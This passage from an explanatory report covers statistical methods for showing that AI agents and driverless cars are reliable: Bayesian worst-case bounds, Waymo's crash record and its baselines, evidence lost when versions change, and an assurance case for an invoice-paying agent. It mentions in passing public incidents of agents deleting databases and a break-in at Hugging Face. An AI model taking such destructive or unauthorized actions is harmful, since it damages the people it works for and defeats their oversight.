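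The method never supports a claim stricter than ε, however long the agent runs without failing. A single serious failure in the 10,000 tasks also cuts the worst-case confidence from 95.7% to about 2% if the deployer thinks the true failure rate could be as low as 1 in 10 million. The least favourable assumption is then that a good agent would almost never fail, so the failure is strong evidence that the agent is bad. The deployer would need about 76,600 tasks in total, with no second failure, to reach 95%.

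Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst case for a different quantity, the chance that a system handles its next m tasks without failing. Given the 90% prior and 10,000 failure-free tasks, the invoice agent has at least an 88% chance of completing the next 10,000 without a serious failure. Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who starts with no opinion, would put that chance at 50%.

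*Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of partial prior during a mission. Its method calculates a range for the rate of a failure that has never happened and updates the range as the robot works, so that the robot can change its plan if the risk becomes too high.

### What can justify the prior?

The prior in this example is a stronger claim about the failure rate than the one the deployer wants to support, so it needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. The starting figure would be the share of similar systems that passed the same checks and later proved free of faults in long use. An assessor should lower this figure if the records of that use are unreliable.

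The invoice agent's deployer has no such history for language models, but it could have one for the program that blocks duplicate payments. The deployer could also test the agent on archived bills. About 230,000 bills without a serious failure would give 90% confidence, in the testing sense, that the serious failure rate on such bills is below 10⁻⁵. Live operation would then mainly serve to check whether current bills resemble the archive. The deployer learns nothing from the calculation if it picks 90% because that puts the final figure above 95%.

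### Too many successes

The formula also assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lets the assessor doubt this. In its model, the probability of failure after a previous failure can differ from the overall failure rate. In the extreme case, a system that succeeds at first keeps succeeding throughout the test, so its successes provide almost no evidence about how often it fails.

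Applied to the invoice agent, with 90% prior confidence and a 1% probability that failures cluster, the model gives these worst-case figures:

| Tasks without a serious failure | If tasks are certainly independent | With 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| 45,000 | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| 300,000 | nearly 100% | 82% |
| 500,000 | nearly 100% | 38% |

A growing record of successes without any failures can eventually reduce confidence. An agent with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ should fail about five times in 500,000 tasks, so if none are recorded, the tasks may have been unusually easy or the grader may be missing failures. Salako and Zhao find that a few isolated failures can therefore support more confidence than none, although clustered failures reduce confidence sharply.

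The fall to 38% is partly due to the worst-case assumption that a good agent fails at exactly 10⁻⁵. If the deployer has reason to think that the agent may have no faults, confidence levels off below 100% instead of falling, but few people would believe that a language model may be faultless. The practical response to a suspiciously clean record is to plant errors and check whether anyone notices them.

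### Waymo's record

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of this kind of evidence. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. It compares the company's crashes with those that human drivers would have over the same distance in the same places:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, expected | Reduction |
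|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

The counts follow from the published reductions. The injury and airbag counts are large enough to establish that Waymo's cars have fewer such crashes than the human average. Only three crashes were serious, so the size of that reduction is less certain, with a 95% interval from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also leaves a crash's severity as "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. If three of these crashes were serious, the reduction would fall to 90%.

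Breaking the figures down by city leaves little data for each one. Atlanta shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes about 15% of the time.

The average also hides differences between types of crash. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

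Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because, it says, it has not driven enough miles for a statistical comparison. At the average US rate, about three people would die over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if no one had died, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, checking the EU's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would take about 750 million miles without a death.

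Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, says a billion miles are needed, according to The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*. That distance would almost certainly reveal an 80% reduction in deaths, but would have only about an even chance of revealing a 50% reduction. At its early 2026 pace, the fleet would reach a billion miles in about 2030.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also provides independent evidence, from a smaller total of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was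 4% higher than human drivers'.

### Which human drivers?

Human drivers don't report every crash, so Waymo raises its figure for human injury crashes, assuming that 32% of them aren't reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

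A second dispute is about which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all drivers, and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. Newer cars therefore explain little of the difference. The effects of distraction and alcohol are harder to exclude, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive.

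Professional drivers might be a fairer comparison for a taxi service. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo has a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says this is wrong. Waymo says that no public data provide both crashes and miles for taxis or ride-hailing across a wide range of outcomes.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A city that wants to know whether its streets have become safer should use its current drivers as the baseline, including drunk drivers, while a city choosing between robotaxis and professional drivers needs data on professionals. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends Waymo's figures but concedes that outside evaluators should do more of the analysis.

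### When evidence expires

Many versions of Waymo's software drove its 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools their data because smaller samples have less statistical power, and it uses a separate process to decide whether each new version is ready. So the crash record is good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about a newly released version.

The problem is worse for the invoice agent. A new model may misread bills that the old one read correctly, and a new sentence in the agent's instructions may change how it handles every bill. A new bank interface may lose more confirmations, and new suppliers may write corrections by hand. If the vendor replaces the model every four months, each version handles about 1.2 million bills. Even with no severe losses, evidence from operation alone could support a limit of only about 1 in 400,000, which is 25 times the severe limit.

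After a change, the deployer has three options. It can retest, which suits a new model or new instructions because rerunning the archived bills takes only days. It can return to a smaller stage, which suits a new bank interface or new suppliers because the archive doesn't contain their behaviour. Or it can carry over part of the old evidence, if it can argue that the new version is no worse.

Zhao and colleagues calculate what such an argument is worth. Suppose the old version of the invoice agent completed 10,000 tasks without a serious failure, with the same 90% prior. To reach 95% confidence that the new version's rate is below 10⁻⁴, the deployer needs:

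| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Failure-free tasks with the new version |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 14,200 |
| 80% | 21,800 |
| 50% | 37,100 |

At 50%, carrying evidence over takes more work than a new zero-failure test of 29,956 tasks. A longer record for the old version doesn't always help either. If the old version looks exceptionally good, the claim that the new version is no worse becomes harder to believe, and the small doubt about that claim matters more.

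The deployer could justify 99% for a change to the layout of the agent's reports, made in ordinary code that runs after the payment. It would struggle to justify 99% for a new model, because showing directly that one model is no worse than another at failure rates near 1 in 10,000 takes about as many tests as testing the new model from scratch.

Evidence about safeguards outside the model stays valid longer than evidence about the model. Replacing the model doesn't change how the bank enforces a cap, so the deployer doesn't have to repeat tests of the cap. It may have to repeat tests of how quickly staff notice errors, because the new model's errors may be less obvious.

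### An assurance case for severe losses

To decide which evidence a change affects, the deployer needs to know what each piece supports. An assurance case sets this out as a claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. Here is one for the invoice agent's severe tier, limited to losses of money:

| Claim | Evidence before launch | Evidence from operation | What would undermine it |
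|---|---|---|---|
| The bank pays at most $50,000 in any 24 hours without a matching order | Code review; payments at and just above the cap, including simultaneous ones | Daily bank statements | A new bank interface |
| Errors that could use up the cap begin on at most 1 in 200,000 bills | 737,800 test bills without one | Number of such errors | A new model; handwritten corrections on over 1% of bills |
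| At most 1 in 100 such errors lasts over 48 hours | 368 planted errors, all stopped in time | Time taken to stop each real error | Staff cuts; long holidays |
| Payments that match an order can't cause a severe loss | Tests that the agent can't create or change orders | Audits of orders and deliveries | False orders by staff |

The second and third claims together limit severe losses to 1 in 20 million bills, which is half the allowance for severe failures. The remaining half covers other severe failures, such as leaks of suppliers' bank details, which need a separate case. The test sizes give 97.5% confidence for each claim and at least 95% for both together. At 3 cents a run, the 737,800 tests would cost about $22,000.

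The first and fourth claims depend on the design and have no failure rate, so the deployer should state its confidence in them separately. A false order from someone in purchasing would defeat the fourth claim, and no amount of testing the agent can rule that out.

Evidence from operation can show the deployer that the case is wrong. If the second claim is true, at most about 18 such errors should begin in a year. Finding 30 would make the claim very hard to believe, even if the cap had prevented every severe loss. The deployer should then reduce the volume or the cap before a loss occurs.

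Waymo similarly makes a safety case before release, breaking its goal, an "absence of unreasonable risk", into hazards with acceptance criteria. After release, it uses the crash record to check whether that process produced safe cars.

### Turning incident reports into rates

Most public reports of agent failures, including the deleted databases and the break-in at Hugging Face, omit the number of tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Similarly, US rules require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles but not the miles they drive. IIHS could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, the only company to volunteer its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, but the mix doesn't show whether crashes are rare.

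The incident count and the number of miles or tasks also have to cover the same activity. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, but the incidents come from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. The incidents also include near misses and software anomalies that no human driver would report to the police. The paper urges caution when comparing this rate with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles.

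Reports need consistent definitions too. IIHS removed hundreds of duplicate records and then judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a typical person to report. Its president, David Harkey, says the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

A useful report on an agent failure would include:

- the severity before any recovery, under a published rule
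- the model, instructions and tools in use
- the number of similar tasks in the same period, including those without incident
- whether the failure caused harm, or what stopped it
- whether other failures had the same cause
- how long it took someone to notice

Deployers may not want to publish their task counts, but they could give them to a vendor, insurer or regulator that publishes totals. These totals could make even the severe tier measurable. Across the vendor's 1,000 customers, an agent exactly at the severe limit would cause 365 severe losses a year. That is enough to measure the rate to within about 10% if the losses are independent and customers report all of them.

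That figure would be an average, and one customer's rate could be many times higher. The vendor would also have to keep the agent's configuration stable long enough to collect the data, or publish a separate figure for each version.
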